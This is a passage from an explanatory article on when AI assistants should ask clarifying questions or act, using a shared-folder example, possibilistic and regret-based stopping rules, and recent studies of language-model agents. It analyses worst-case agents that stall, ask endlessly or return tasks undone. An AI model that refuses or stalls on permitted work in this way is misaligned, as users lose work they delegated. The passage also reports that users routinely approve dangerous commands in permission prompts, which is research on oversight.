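Tolerating errors in the answers took two to three times as many questions, but the agent almost always found the best option. The other method's low percentages may understate how well it did, because they count choosing the second-best of 1,000 options as a failure. A person might accept that risk to avoid twenty extra questions when choosing a sandwich, but would not when their only copy of a manuscript is at stake.

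### When the model of the user is wrong

A conflict can also arise when every answer is right but none of the agent's hypotheses describes the user. The sandwich agent assumes the user gives fixed weights to flavour and price, but some people dislike a low grade on either. An ordered weighted average can describe such a person. It sorts each option's grades from lowest to highest and weights each grade by its position. With a weight of 0.7 on the lower grade, fish is worth 5.2 and duck 3.

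Adam and Destercke simulated users of this kind while the agent assumed fixed weights for the criteria. The conflict became clear when users cared mostly about an option's lowest grade or answered entirely at random. It took longer to appear when the position weights were random, because those users' preferences were often close to a plain average. The users with ordered averages also answered at random 30 per cent of the time, so a conflict in a given run could have come from the model or from a wrong answer.

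In a follow-up, *Handling Inconsistent Preferences using Possibilities and Information Fusion*, Adam and Destercke (2023) simulated users whose preferences could include interactions between criteria. For example, a good grade on one criterion might matter more when another was also good. An agent that assumed little or no interaction found a conflict in 8 per cent of cases after five answers, 30 per cent after ten and 40 per cent after fifteen. Adam and Destercke attribute the cases without a conflict to users whose preferences involved no complex interaction.

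A wrong model that produces no conflict may do little harm. The user who puts 0.7 on the lower grade ranks the sandwiches ham, cheese, fish, duck. A user with a fixed flavour weight of 0.6 ranks them the same way, so no comparison between these sandwiches could reveal the wrong model, but the agent would still find the first user's favourite. In the poster of the follow-up, Adam and Destercke report an average loss of 0.009 when the agent did not detect the missing interactions, compared with 0.095 when it did.

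The agent was also allowed to switch to the right model after a conflict. When the new model had no more parameters than the old one, the average loss fell from 0.103 to 0.006. When it had twice as many, to allow for interactions, the loss fell only from 0.095 to 0.068, perhaps because the agent had too much left to learn.

### Finding the answers that clash

To locate a mistake, the agent can sort the answers into maximal coherent subsets. At least one hypothesis fits all the answers in a subset, but none would if any other answer were added. The sandwich user said that she preferred fish to duck, duck to cheese and duck to ham. Her answers about fish and ham conflict, but her answer about cheese is compatible with either, so one subset contains the fish and cheese answers and the other contains the ham and cheese answers. The agent can keep the subset it has more confidence in. It can also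 assume that two of the three answers are right without deciding which two. That leaves weights between about 0.64 and 0.67 and weights of at least 0.7.

The 2023 follow-up compared several repairs by the average difference in value between the user's favourite option and the recommended one. According to Destercke's talk, the tests used 100 simulations with 20 answers each.

| Method | Average loss |
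|---|---|
| Take answers as certain | 0.125 |
| Use confidence levels without repair | 0.037 |
| Naive correction | 0.233 |
| Assume that a given number of answers are right | 0.130 |
| Keep the most certain coherent group | 0.046 |
| Keep the best coherent group | 0.007 |

Destercke calls the last method an "unreachable gold standard" because the agent can't tell which group is best without knowing the user's preferences. The best feasible repair did slightly worse than no repair. These results give the agent little reason to correct answers on its own, but it can still use the groups to choose which answers to ask about.

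Wrong answers can be hard to identify. *Identifying and repairing inconsistencies in preference elicitation* (Adam and Destercke, 2022) gives an example in which three right and three wrong answers form four overlapping groups of similar size. A wrong model of the user's preferences can be easier to recognise. A user who cares most about whichever grade is lower, flavour or price, seems to favour flavour in some questions and price in others, so her answers can split into two separate groups of about equal size.

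### Resolving a conflict

If the user is available, the agent should show her the conflicting answers and ask whether one was wrong. Destercke sketches such a dialogue. The user finds a recommendation implausible, and the agent names the two statements it relied on, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.3. She replaces the less certain one with its opposite, at a confidence of 0.6, and the agent reverses its recommendation. Nobody has yet tested this dialogue with real users.

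Sometimes a user's answers are inconsistent as a set even though no two of them conflict. In an example from Gaudillier and colleagues, a user says that criterion 1 matters at least as much as criterion 2, that criterion 3 matters at least as much as criterion 1, and that she prefers option c to option b. Compared with option b, option c is 3 points better on criterion 2 but 3 points worse on criterion 3 and 2 points worse on criterion 1. Her three statements can't all be true, though any two of them can, so the agent has to show her all three.

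A person may also have no settled preference to report. Research on preference reversals and framing effects found that people's choices can depend on how someone asks the question. LAMSADE, a French laboratory for decision research, credits this research with making theorists question the nature of preferences. When a person has no settled preference, neither of two conflicting answers is a mistake, and the agent should let her make a new choice instead of asking which answer was wrong.

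If the agent can't reach the user, it can drop the less certain answer. The quickest method discards every answer whose confidence is no higher than the degree of conflict, but Gaudillier and colleagues point out that this also discards answers unrelated to the conflict, another form of the drowning effect. Searching for a group of mutually consistent answers avoids that loss but takes much more computation, and different groups can support opposite conclusions. When that happens over an irreversible action, such as deleting the drafts, the agent should wait for the user if waiting does no serious harm.

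If the user confirms all the conflicting answers, or new conflicts keep appearing after she has corrected the old ones, the agent should doubt its model. Destercke suggests switching to a more flexible model, or assigning confidence levels to the model's assumptions so that the user's answers can count against those assumptions. He describes both ideas as speculative.

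## Rules that end the questioning

An agent that allows for mistaken answers asks more questions than one that treats every answer as certain. A worst-case agent has no natural point at which to stop asking, because it can always think of another way it might offend, and on a ranked scale a hundred interruptions count as no worse than one. It therefore needs a stopping rule, a condition set in advance under which it asks no more questions. But a limit on questions can leave the agent once again unable to act, so it also needs to know what to do after the last answer.

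### Always another objection

Suppose the user tells the assistant to delete the old drafts. The assistant wonders whether she would want to keep the drafts of unfinished reports. That hypothesis fits what she said and no evidence contradicts it, so it has possibility 1, and deleting all the drafts is worth 0 under it. The assistant asks, and she tells it to delete those too. It then wonders about drafts that contain a colleague's comments. Each question looks worthwhile at the time, because a clear answer raises the best score from 0.2 to 0.8.

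The questioning ends if the list of hypotheses is fixed and each truthful answer rules out at least one. With n hypotheses, n − 1 questions are enough. The questioning goes on forever only if the agent adds hypotheses as fast as the user removes them.

Doubt about the answers can have the same effect even when the list is fixed. Suppose the assistant has 0.6 confidence in each answer and combines answers by multiplication. Deletion scores 0.6 after the user says "delete" once, 0.84 after the second time and 0.936 after the third. The score never reaches 1, so asking the same question again always gains something. If the assistant combines answers by the minimum instead, repeating the question gains nothing.

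### A hundred interruptions for the price of one

An ordinary Markov decision process adds up the penalties from each step. Levels on a ranked scale can't be added, so Sabbadin gives a course of events the value of its worst state. If one interruption limits the user's satisfaction to 0.8, a hundred interruptions limit it no further. Asking a hundred questions and then doing exactly the right thing scores 0.8, which beats asking one question and achieving 0.6.

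Sabbadin notes that, among the policies with the best score, his algorithm finds those that guarantee the shortest path to the goal. This favors shorter plans only when scores tie. A leximin comparison has the same limitation. It would rank one interruption scored at 0.8 above a hundred such interruptions, but it would still rank the hundred above a single result scored at 0.6.

The repair is to let satisfaction fall with the total number of questions. Let c(n) be the highest satisfaction the user can reach after n questions, with c(0) = 1 and then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If the user answers truthfully, a plan scores

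min over all h of max(1 − π(h), min(c(n(h)), u(a(h), h)))

where n(h) is the number of questions she would have to answer if h were true, and a(h) is the action the agent would then take.

In the folder example, the assistant can ask whether it may delete the drafts and, if not, whether it may archive them. If she wants them deleted (D), one question is enough and the result is worth 0.8. If she wants them archived (K) or left where they are (N), she has to answer two questions and the result is worth 0.6. In the worst case, the plan therefore scores 0.6 instead of 0.8, which is still more than the 0.2 for leaving the folder alone. A fourth question can never help, because even a perfect result after four questions is worth only 0.2, the same as leaving the folder alone.

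The falling ceiling can also make the assistant act with some doubt remaining. Suppose N has possibility 0.4 and she says "no" to deletion. Archiving now scores 0.6. With a fixed ceiling of 0.8, the assistant would ask a second question, because that would raise the score to 0.8. The falling ceiling limits the score after a second question to 0.6, so the assistant archives the drafts at once and accepts a small risk that she wanted them left alone.

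The number of questions the agent asks depends on how harmful waiting is. If leaving the folder alone were worth 0 under every hypothesis, a fourth question could be worth asking after all. The method needs nothing added to do this, but someone has to judge, for example, that getting the right result after four questions is as bad as having an untidy folder.

### Four stopping rules compared

Researchers who work with numerical utilities have used four kinds of limit.

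| The agent stops when | What this guarantees | What it leaves open | Who can choose the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum regret is below a threshold | No other action would have been better by more than the threshold | How many questions this takes | Someone who knows how large a loss the user would accept |
| No question is worth its cost | Each question reduced regret by more than it cost | How much regret remains | Someone who can express an interruption as a loss of utility |
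| It has asked a fixed number of questions | The user answers no more than that number | How good the result is | The user, or a designer on her behalf |
| The conflict between answers exceeds a limit | The agent does not keep relying on answers that clash | Whether answers that agree are right | The designer who sets the confidence in each answer |

All the guarantees about regret assume that the answers are right and that one of the hypotheses describes the user.

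In the sandwich example, the maximum regret after "Ham or duck?" is 0 if the user chose duck and 0.8 if she chose ham. An agent with a threshold of 1 stops asking after either answer, but an agent with a threshold of 0.5 has to ask a second question if she chose ham.

A threshold alone may require a great many questions when there are too many options to list. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) limits the number by working in rounds. The program generates a group of candidates, such as round trips through 300 cities judged on seven criteria. The person compares pairs until the maximum regret within the group is no higher than the threshold, and the program then builds the next group from the candidates closest to the winner. Regret within a group reaches zero once the person has compared all the candidates, so a group of S candidates never needs more than S² questions. For the 300-city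 trips, the program needed at most 25 questions in total. But the threshold covers only candidates that the program generated, so a better trip may exist outside the group.

The second rule in the table comes from Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001), in *UCP-Networks*, which describes a way of splitting a person's utility into small parts that depend on each other. Their procedure repeats four steps:

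1. Compute the minimax regret, and stop if it is below the threshold.
2. For each possible question, compute how far regret is certain to fall whatever the answer.
3. Stop if no question guarantees a fall larger than its cost.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the largest guaranteed fall, and update.

The costs also limit the number of questions. Each question removes more regret than it costs, and truthful answers never increase regret. In the sandwich example, regret starts at 3, so if each question costs 1, the agent can ask at most two. It asks only one, because "Cheese or duck?" leaves a regret of at most 0.57, which is less than the cost of another question.

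Boutilier and colleagues name two weaknesses of this procedure. First, it misses sequences of questions that help only in combination, such as the two yes-or-no questions about the folder. If each question costs 0.1, the pair would remove the whole regret of 0.8 for a total cost of 0.2, so the agent should compare the costs and benefits of whole plans of questions. Second, they concede that comparing a worst-case improvement with a cost is questionable. The cost is certain, but an answer often brings more improvement than the guaranteed minimum, so the rule tends to end the questioning too early.

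The possibilistic method of Adam and Destercke combines a regret threshold, a maximum number of questions and a limit on inconsistency, and the agent stops asking as soon as it reaches any of them. In the printed algorithm, the question counter starts at 0 and the loop runs while the counter is no higher than the maximum, so a maximum of 15 allows 16 questions. The loop also continues while regret is at or above the threshold, so a threshold of exactly 0 never ends the loop.

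The effect of the conflict limit depends on how the agent combines answers. Suppose every answer has a confidence of 0.7. If the agent takes the minimum, each hypothesis has possibility 1 or 0.3, so the degree of conflict is either 0 or 0.7. Any limit below 0.7 stops the agent at the first conflict, and any higher limit never stops it. If the agent multiplies, a hypothesis that contradicts two answers has possibility 0.09. The conflict is then 0.7 when the best hypothesis contradicts one answer and 0.91 when it contradicts two, so a limit of 0.8 lets the agent continue after one mistake but not two.

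The agent should check whether the answers conflict before it checks regret. In the earlier sandwich example, where three answers conflicted, an agent with a threshold of 1 that checked regret first would have found a misleading regret of 0.9, stopped asking questions, and reported a good recommendation.

### A learner that defers to a mentor

A cautious agent might also learn to need less help over time. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that learns from rewards and can let a mentor, such as a human, choose an action for it. The agent is uncertain about how the world works and which actions bring rewards, so it assigns a probability to each world-model it considers. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β, such as 95 per cent, and ignores the rest. It then looks for the policy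 with the highest expected reward in the worst of the models it kept. Y denotes this worst-case value.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities. It calculates the value X of following that mentor in that world, and draws a random positive number Z. It defers if

X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

The agent is therefore more likely to defer when the mentor might do much better. When every policy is worthless in the worst case, a strict pessimist with no mentor would have no reason to prefer any action, whereas this agent lets the mentor decide.

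The results rest on these assumptions:

- The true world is among a countable set of world-models, each with a positive prior probability.
- The mentor's policy is among a countable set of policies, each with a positive prior probability.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive minimum. This ensures that Y = 0 happens only finitely often.
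- The random number Z can be arbitrarily close to 0 and can also be greater than 1.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually falls short of the mentor's by at most an arbitrarily small amount, and that the probability of deferring goes to 0. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, worth 1, and tails, worth 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, so it doesn't just copy the mentor.

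This agent never runs out of imagined objections either. For any event that has never happened and that its world-models can describe, one of those models matches the true world until the event occurs, after which all rewards are 0. Experience can't refute this model as long as the event doesn't happen, so its probability stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. With β close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause such an event for the first time, though the mentor might. But the agent doesn't have to ask about each imagined disaster, because it only needs one policy with a good enough worst case, and it learns which policies qualify from the mentor and from its own rewards.

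The theorems describe an idealized agent, which Cohen and Hutter say is computable in reasonable time only when the set of world-models is very simple. The results hold in the limit and don't specify how long the agent takes to match the mentor. Cohen and Hutter explain that no general bound on the agent's regret is possible because some environments contain traps, which are mistakes the agent can't recover from.

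The agent also might never stop asking, even if its probability of deferring goes to 0. If it deferred with probability 1/t at step t, it would defer about 7.5 times on average in the first 1,000 steps and 14.4 times in the first million, and the total would keep growing. The agent's rule also has no penalty for using the mentor's time. An assistant would have another problem, since it usually can't observe how satisfied its user is.

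*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) states both aims explicitly for another agent with a mentor. The agent should eventually avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, and the share of steps at which it asks for help should go to zero. Each payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at one step, and the agent maximizes the product of the payoffs. Small risks therefore accumulate, unlike interruptions on the ordinal scale. If each of 100 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is only 37 per cent.

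### When the permitted questions are not enough

Cohen and Hutter's agent can always hand over a decision, but an assistant may have only one question left. Suppose that question must be a yes-or-no question about the folder, and D, K and N are all fully possible. As before, every such question scores 0.2, the same as doing nothing, so a strict pessimist asks none, even though the limit was meant only to spare the user a second question.

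The same happens with more hypotheses and questions. In the earlier case, sixteen hypotheses each call for a different action, so the assistant needs at least four yes-or-no answers. The falling ceiling makes a fourth question worthless, so the assistant is paralyzed before it asks anything.

Leonard Savage raised a similar objection to worst-case rules in 1954. According to Sadler's *Minimax and the Value of Information* (2012), Savage's main concern was that an agent following such a rule might ignore even extensive information. Sadler confirms that in some cases no experiment has any value to the agent.

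Epstein and Ji (2017), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, study an agent that has a set of probabilities and may pay to watch a noisy signal before it acts. In one version, it can bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls or on an urn whose mixture it doesn't know, and the signal gradually reveals the unknown mixture. They show that it can be optimal not to watch the signal at all. If watching for a while is optimal, the agent never bets on the known urn afterwards.

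In another version, the agent tests two hypotheses. It should stop whenever everyone who held just one of its probability distributions would stop, but stopping may also be right when all of them would continue. Epstein and Ji's agent can refuse to learn because the signal's worst-case benefit can be too small to cover its cost. This differs from the avoidance of free answers described earlier, since the agent never departs from its own earlier plan.

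Leximin solves part of the problem, because it breaks the tie in favor of asking about deletion. With sixteen hypotheses, an agent using leximin could ask about three of them, one at a time. It would find the right action if one of those three were true, but under the other thirteen it would interrupt the user three times and still do nothing.

### After the last question

If the assistant still can't act, it could ignore hypotheses below some level of plausibility. Amgoud and Prade note that pessimistic utility already neglects extremely unusual consequences, and that how plausible a consequence must be to count depends on the decision. A fixed cut-off goes further, because it applies whatever the decision. Suppose D and K have possibility 1, N has 0.8, and one yes-or-no question is left. "May I delete the drafts?" scores only 0.2. If the assistant ignores every hypothesis with possibility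 below 1, a "no" leaves only K, so it can archive the drafts, and the question scores 0.8. But if N is true, the assistant then moves files against the user's wishes. The cut-off also doesn't help when the hypotheses that block each other are all fully possible. The assistant should leave ignored hypotheses out of the scores but keep them in memory, since a later answer might rule out all the others.

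Switching to minimax regret can also let the agent act, as it did when the assistant had no permission to delete and only D and K were left. However, this rule requires numerical utilities, and if the assistant archives the drafts when D is true, the user ends up slightly worse off than if the assistant had done nothing.

Regret doesn't make every question valuable, however. Sadler finds that there is always some hypothetical experiment that a minimax-regret agent would pay for. A question whose answer fully revealed the user's preferences would be one, because it would reduce regret to zero. But the questions the assistant is allowed to ask may reveal less. Sadler cites Parmigiani, who found relevant experiments that such an agent would never pay for, but adds that the same is true of agents with exact probabilities.

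The assistant can hedge by taking a reversible partial step, such as moving the drafts to a holding folder, from which it can restore them on request. But somebody still has to finish the job later. The step may also be less reversible than the assistant thinks. Moving a file can break links to it or interrupt a colleague who is editing it, and restoring the file doesn't give the colleague back the lost time.

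The last option is to return the task and say what is unresolved. The assistant could write, "I haven't changed anything. You don't want the drafts deleted, but I don't know whether to archive them or leave them in place." This is more useful than silently doing nothing, because the user learns what she needs to decide and can do so when it suits her. She still has to do some of the thinking she wanted to delegate. If waiting is harmful, the message also has to reach her in time. For example, if tonight's backup will fail without more disk space, the assistant should tell her this afternoon.

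### A procedure for asking, acting or declining

These rules form one procedure. Before the assistant starts, the designer sets the ceilings, the confidence in each answer, the conflict limit and any maximum number of questions, and marks which actions are irreversible.

1. List the hypotheses and the available actions, including the default and any reversible partial step. Add a hypothesis later only if something the user says or does suggests it.
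2. Score each action by its pessimistic utility, limited by the ceiling for the questions already asked.
3. Score every plan of questions that is still allowed. If the best plan beats the best action, ask its first question. If the two tie, compare their second-worst results, and so on, and act if they still tie.
4. After an answer, update the hypotheses and check for conflict. If the conflict exceeds the limit, show the user the answers that clash and ask her to correct them, which counts as another question. Then go back to step 2.
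5. If no plan of questions is better than acting, take the best action, unless it is the default.
6. If the default is best because every other action is blocked, consider a plausibility cut-off or minimax regret, but only for actions that can be undone. If neither frees the assistant to act, return the task with a statement of what is unresolved.

In the folder example with only yes-or-no questions, deleting and archiving each score 0, and leaving the folder alone scores 0.2. The two-question plan scores 0.6, so the assistant asks, "May I delete the drafts?" The user says "no", which leaves K and N. Archiving still scores 0 because of N, and leaving the folder alone scores 0.2. A second question guarantees 0.6, so the assistant asks whether it may archive the drafts. The user says "yes", and the assistant archives them. A third question could score at most 0.4.

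If the assistant can ask, "Which of the three do you want?", that question scores 0.8, so the assistant asks it instead and learns from one answer which option the person wants.

Suppose the designer allows only one yes-or-no question. Asking about deletion has the same worst result as doing nothing, 0.2, but a better second-worst result, 0.8 against 0.2, so the assistant asks. If she says "yes", it deletes the drafts. If she says "no", K and N are both fully possible, so a cut-off can't remove either. Under minimax regret, the assistant would also leave the folder alone, because archiving has a maximum regret of 1 and inaction only 0.8. The assistant therefore returns the task and tells her it still needs to know whether to archive the drafts.

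Finally, suppose two questions are allowed and she says "no" to both deleting and archiving. Only hypothesis N remains, so the assistant leaves the folder alone, which now looks like the right action rather than a failure to act. The next day she complains that the drafts are still cluttering the folder, so none of the three hypotheses fits everything she has said. If the designer set no fixed maximum number of questions, a third question can still achieve 0.4, compared with 0.2 for doing nothing, so the assistant shows her the two answers and asks what she had in mind. She may have wanted the drafts merged into a single file, which was not among the hypotheses.

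## The cost to the user and tests with language-model assistants

In the procedure above, each question lowers the highest satisfaction the user can reach, but the levels are invented. The actual loss depends on what the question requires of the user, when it reaches her, and whether she still reads such questions. One developer of a coding assistant has published figures on the last point. In 2026, four research groups studied when language-model assistants should ask questions, though almost entirely with simulated users.

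### What a question takes from the user

A question interrupts the user, who has to stop what she is doing, read it, and find her place again afterwards. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites two older studies of this. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) showed that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task, and Mark and colleagues (2008) measured the burden of recovering from badly timed interruptions. Both studies predate AI agents, and neither result translates directly into a level such as 0.8.

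The assistant may also have to wait for the user's reply. If she is in meetings until four, a two-minute job can take all afternoon. The assistant can do other work in the meantime, but only work that doesn't depend on her answer.

To answer a clarifying question, the user has to understand the choice. "May I delete the drafts?" is short, but to answer it well she has to remember which drafts are in the folder, whether any of them is the only copy and whether a colleague still needs one. She may have delegated the job to avoid thinking about this.

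Asking the user before acting also shifts part of the responsibility to them. If an assistant deletes the wrong file without asking, the mistake belongs to its developer or whoever deployed it, but if the user said "yes" first, it is at least partly theirs, even if they had no good way to judge. A developer could therefore make an assistant ask a lot of questions mainly to shift the blame.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value of Information* that questions can also intrude on privacy, because an assistant may have to ask about medical symptoms or other sensitive matters to resolve an ambiguity. They say that users should be able to decline a question. This is reasonable, but it causes a problem for the worst-case rule. A refusal leaves all the hypotheses about the folder in place, so the assistant's best score stays at 0.2. If a refusal is fully possible, even "Which of the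 three do you want?" scores only 0.2. If a refusal has possibility 0.4, the question scores 0.6.

### Approval as a habit

Coding assistants often ask for permission before they run a command, which lets their developers measure how often users agree. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless.

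A controlled study gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review is weak. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than real users, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. If people stop reading after many prompts, that would explain the drop, but testers who saw 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways.

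If these rates held for real users, an approval would be only weak evidence that a command was safe. Suppose a command has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous, and users approve every safe command and 86.4 per cent of the dangerous ones. An approval then lowers the chance of danger only to about 46 per cent. If users approve 95 per cent of the dangerous commands, the rate late in a long session, it falls only to about 49 per cent.

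Routine approval also undermines the case for asking in the folder example. If the user might say "yes" to "May I delete the drafts?" whatever she wants, a "yes" leaves all three hypotheses fully possible: that she wants the drafts deleted (D), archived (K) or left where they are (N). The best score afterwards is still 0.2, so asking is worth no more than leaving the folder alone. But an assistant that takes her "yes" at face value deletes the drafts even if she wants to keep them, whereas its caution would have made it leave them in place if it had not asked.

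The assistant could put less confidence in an approval that the user gives after many prompts. But it would then be paralyzed more often, so this is no substitute for an answer she has thought about.

Users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans the coding assistant presents, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for single permissions. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one just to ask for changes. Still, the figures are a reason to group decisions. The robot in the earlier building example asked about one carpet or door at a time because such answers are easy to interpret. If a robot asked dozens of these questions, its user might approve a dirty carpet as automatically as the testers approved dangerous commands.

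Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent have used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, in which the share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20 per cent among new users to over 40 per cent among experienced ones. Experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

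### What developers say about when to ask

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, gives almost the same example as the shared folder. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The October 2025 version advises the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This resembles the search for blocking hypotheses, since an assumption is worth asking about only if a different one would make the action wrong. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* balanced this advice by adding that agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling their side effects in the real world.

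Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* distinguishes information an agent can look up from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. An agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that never stops may misread what the user wanted. Anthropic says it trains its Claude models on ambiguous situations and rewards them for pausing instead of assuming. Claude's Constitution, which shapes this training, also favours raising concerns and seeking clarification.

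Both companies accept that an agent can ask too much or too little, but in these statements neither specifies how large a mistake has to be to justify an interruption. Deciding that requires measuring the mistake and the interruption on the same scale.

### A price for each question

Dong and colleagues did this in January 2026. Their agent uses the expected value of information, as defined earlier, and gets the probabilities from a language model:

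1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. For each candidate question, it predicts how likely each answer would be under each of these hypotheses.
3. It imagines each answer in turn and estimates the probabilities again.
4. The agent subtracts a fixed cost from the value of each question and asks the one with the largest remaining gain, or acts if no question gains more than it costs.

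The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. In the first, the agent had to guess which of 100 animals the user had in mind, for a reward of 1. In the second, it had to identify one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10. In the third, it saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. The fourth was an online shop where they had removed details from the requests, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt".

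Dong and colleagues compared their rule with asking no questions, asking a fixed number, letting the model decide by its own judgment, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They report that their rule matched or beat the best of these alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. This is a respectable result because they tried several settings for the alternatives and used the best ones, while their own rule needed no tuning.

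The advantage disappeared when questions had a high cost. The table shows the average reward for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animals and diseases combined, after subtracting the cost of the questions.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative | What the best alternative did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
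| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Asked nothing |

With accurate estimates, the rule should on average never do worse than asking nothing, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the burden on the user. Unless the loss of 0.96 in the last row was bad luck, the model overestimated how much it would learn. An assistant with this fault would ask too many questions when interruptions burden the user most.

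The new rule has a clear advantage over a confidence threshold, which ignores what is at stake. Suppose asking a question carries a penalty of 0.05 and raises the chance of a correct answer by three percentage points. If the reward for a correct answer is 1, the expected gain is 0.03, so the question isn't worth asking. If the reward is 10, the expected gain is 0.3, so it is worth asking. In one comparison with this penalty, the agent using the new rule kept asking about a patient's illness for several rounds after the agent using a confidence threshold had stopped.

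When Dong and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with how often its top guess was right, the match was reasonable for animals but worse for diagnoses, where the stakes are higher. They suspect this is because symptoms are complicated and noisy. The experiment also gave the agent a ready-made set of questions with fixed answers, so it tested the decision to ask but not the ability to think of a good question.

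### When an answer comes too late

The value of an answer also depends on how much the agent has already done. In an example from Gulati and colleagues, an agent preparing a quarterly report takes 30 actions to build a table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. The earlier proof that a free answer can't hurt the possibilistic agent assumes that every action is still available after the answer. That assumption fails once the agent has acted on a guess and can't undo the action.

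In May 2026, Gulati and colleagues measured the effect of delaying clarification in more than 6,000 runs. They took 84 tasks with some information missing and gave the agent that information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the expected number of actions. For comparison, they ran each task under two other conditions, with full instructions and with no clarification. The clarification arrived as a message from the user, so the agent didn't have to ask for it. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

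| Tasks and missing information | Full instructions | Told at 10% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool tasks, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Short tool tasks, data source | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Code repair, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Code repair, data source | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the short tasks, which took 6 to 20 actions, learning the goal early was nearly as good as having full instructions, and learning it halfway through hardly helped. Information about the data source lost its value more slowly, perhaps because agents could discover some of it by exploring. In a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, agents mostly failed even with full instructions, so timing made little difference.

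The paper's figures only partly support the stronger claim in its summary, that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. In the short tasks, learning the data source 90 per cent of the way through gave a lower score than never learning it, but there were 28 combinations of task and model, so the gap amounts to about two cases. In code repair, learning the goal or the data source late was still clearly better than never learning it. Wasted work did grow steadily with delay. In the simulated company, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero to 22 per cent.

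Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each in the simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. But GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3 per cent of its sessions, and Claude in 11 per cent. The models differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in success to their questions, and all three now have successors that may ask differently.

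*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, June 2026) supports the idea that more questions don't always help. In its tests, one language model handled requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline, and a second, small model could ask the customers follow-up questions. Without this helper, the agent completed 15.4 per cent of the tasks. With an untrained helper, which stepped in 4.2 times per task, success fell slightly, to 14.9 per cent. The researchers then trained the helper, rewarding questions whose answers raised the probability it gave to the customer's true goal. The trained helper stepped in only 1.3 times per task, and success rose to 17.8 per cent. With a helper trained to ask questions that another language model rated highly, success was 13.2 per cent, lower than with no helper.

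### Acting first and being corrected

All of these agents choose between asking and acting on what they know. A person who watches an assistant work can also correct it afterwards. In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, presented a system called REVOIR that takes this into account. It compares two values:

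V(ask) = expected reward of acting after the answer − cost of the question − cost of the answer

V(act) = expected reward of acting now + expected reward of acting again after a correction − cost of the correction

REVOIR asks only if V(ask) is higher than V(act). It subtracts the burden of an action, such as the time the user needs to read a long reply, from the action's reward. If the user can't correct the result, the last two terms of V(act) are left out.

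The folder example, with invented numbers, shows the effect. Suppose the user is equally likely to want the drafts deleted or archived, the right result is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and asking the user lowers the value by 0.1, as does a correction. Asking first is then worth 0.9. If the assistant archives the drafts without asking and the user can't correct it, the average value is 0.5, so it should ask. If the user can correct it, archiving is right half the time and needs a correction the other half, for an average of 0.95, so archiving first is better than asking. Deleting first is still worth 0.5, because a correction can't bring the drafts back.

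She also has to notice the mistake to correct it. If she notices only half the time, archiving first is worth 0.725, and the assistant should ask after all. Someone who barely reads permission prompts may not check finished work closely either.

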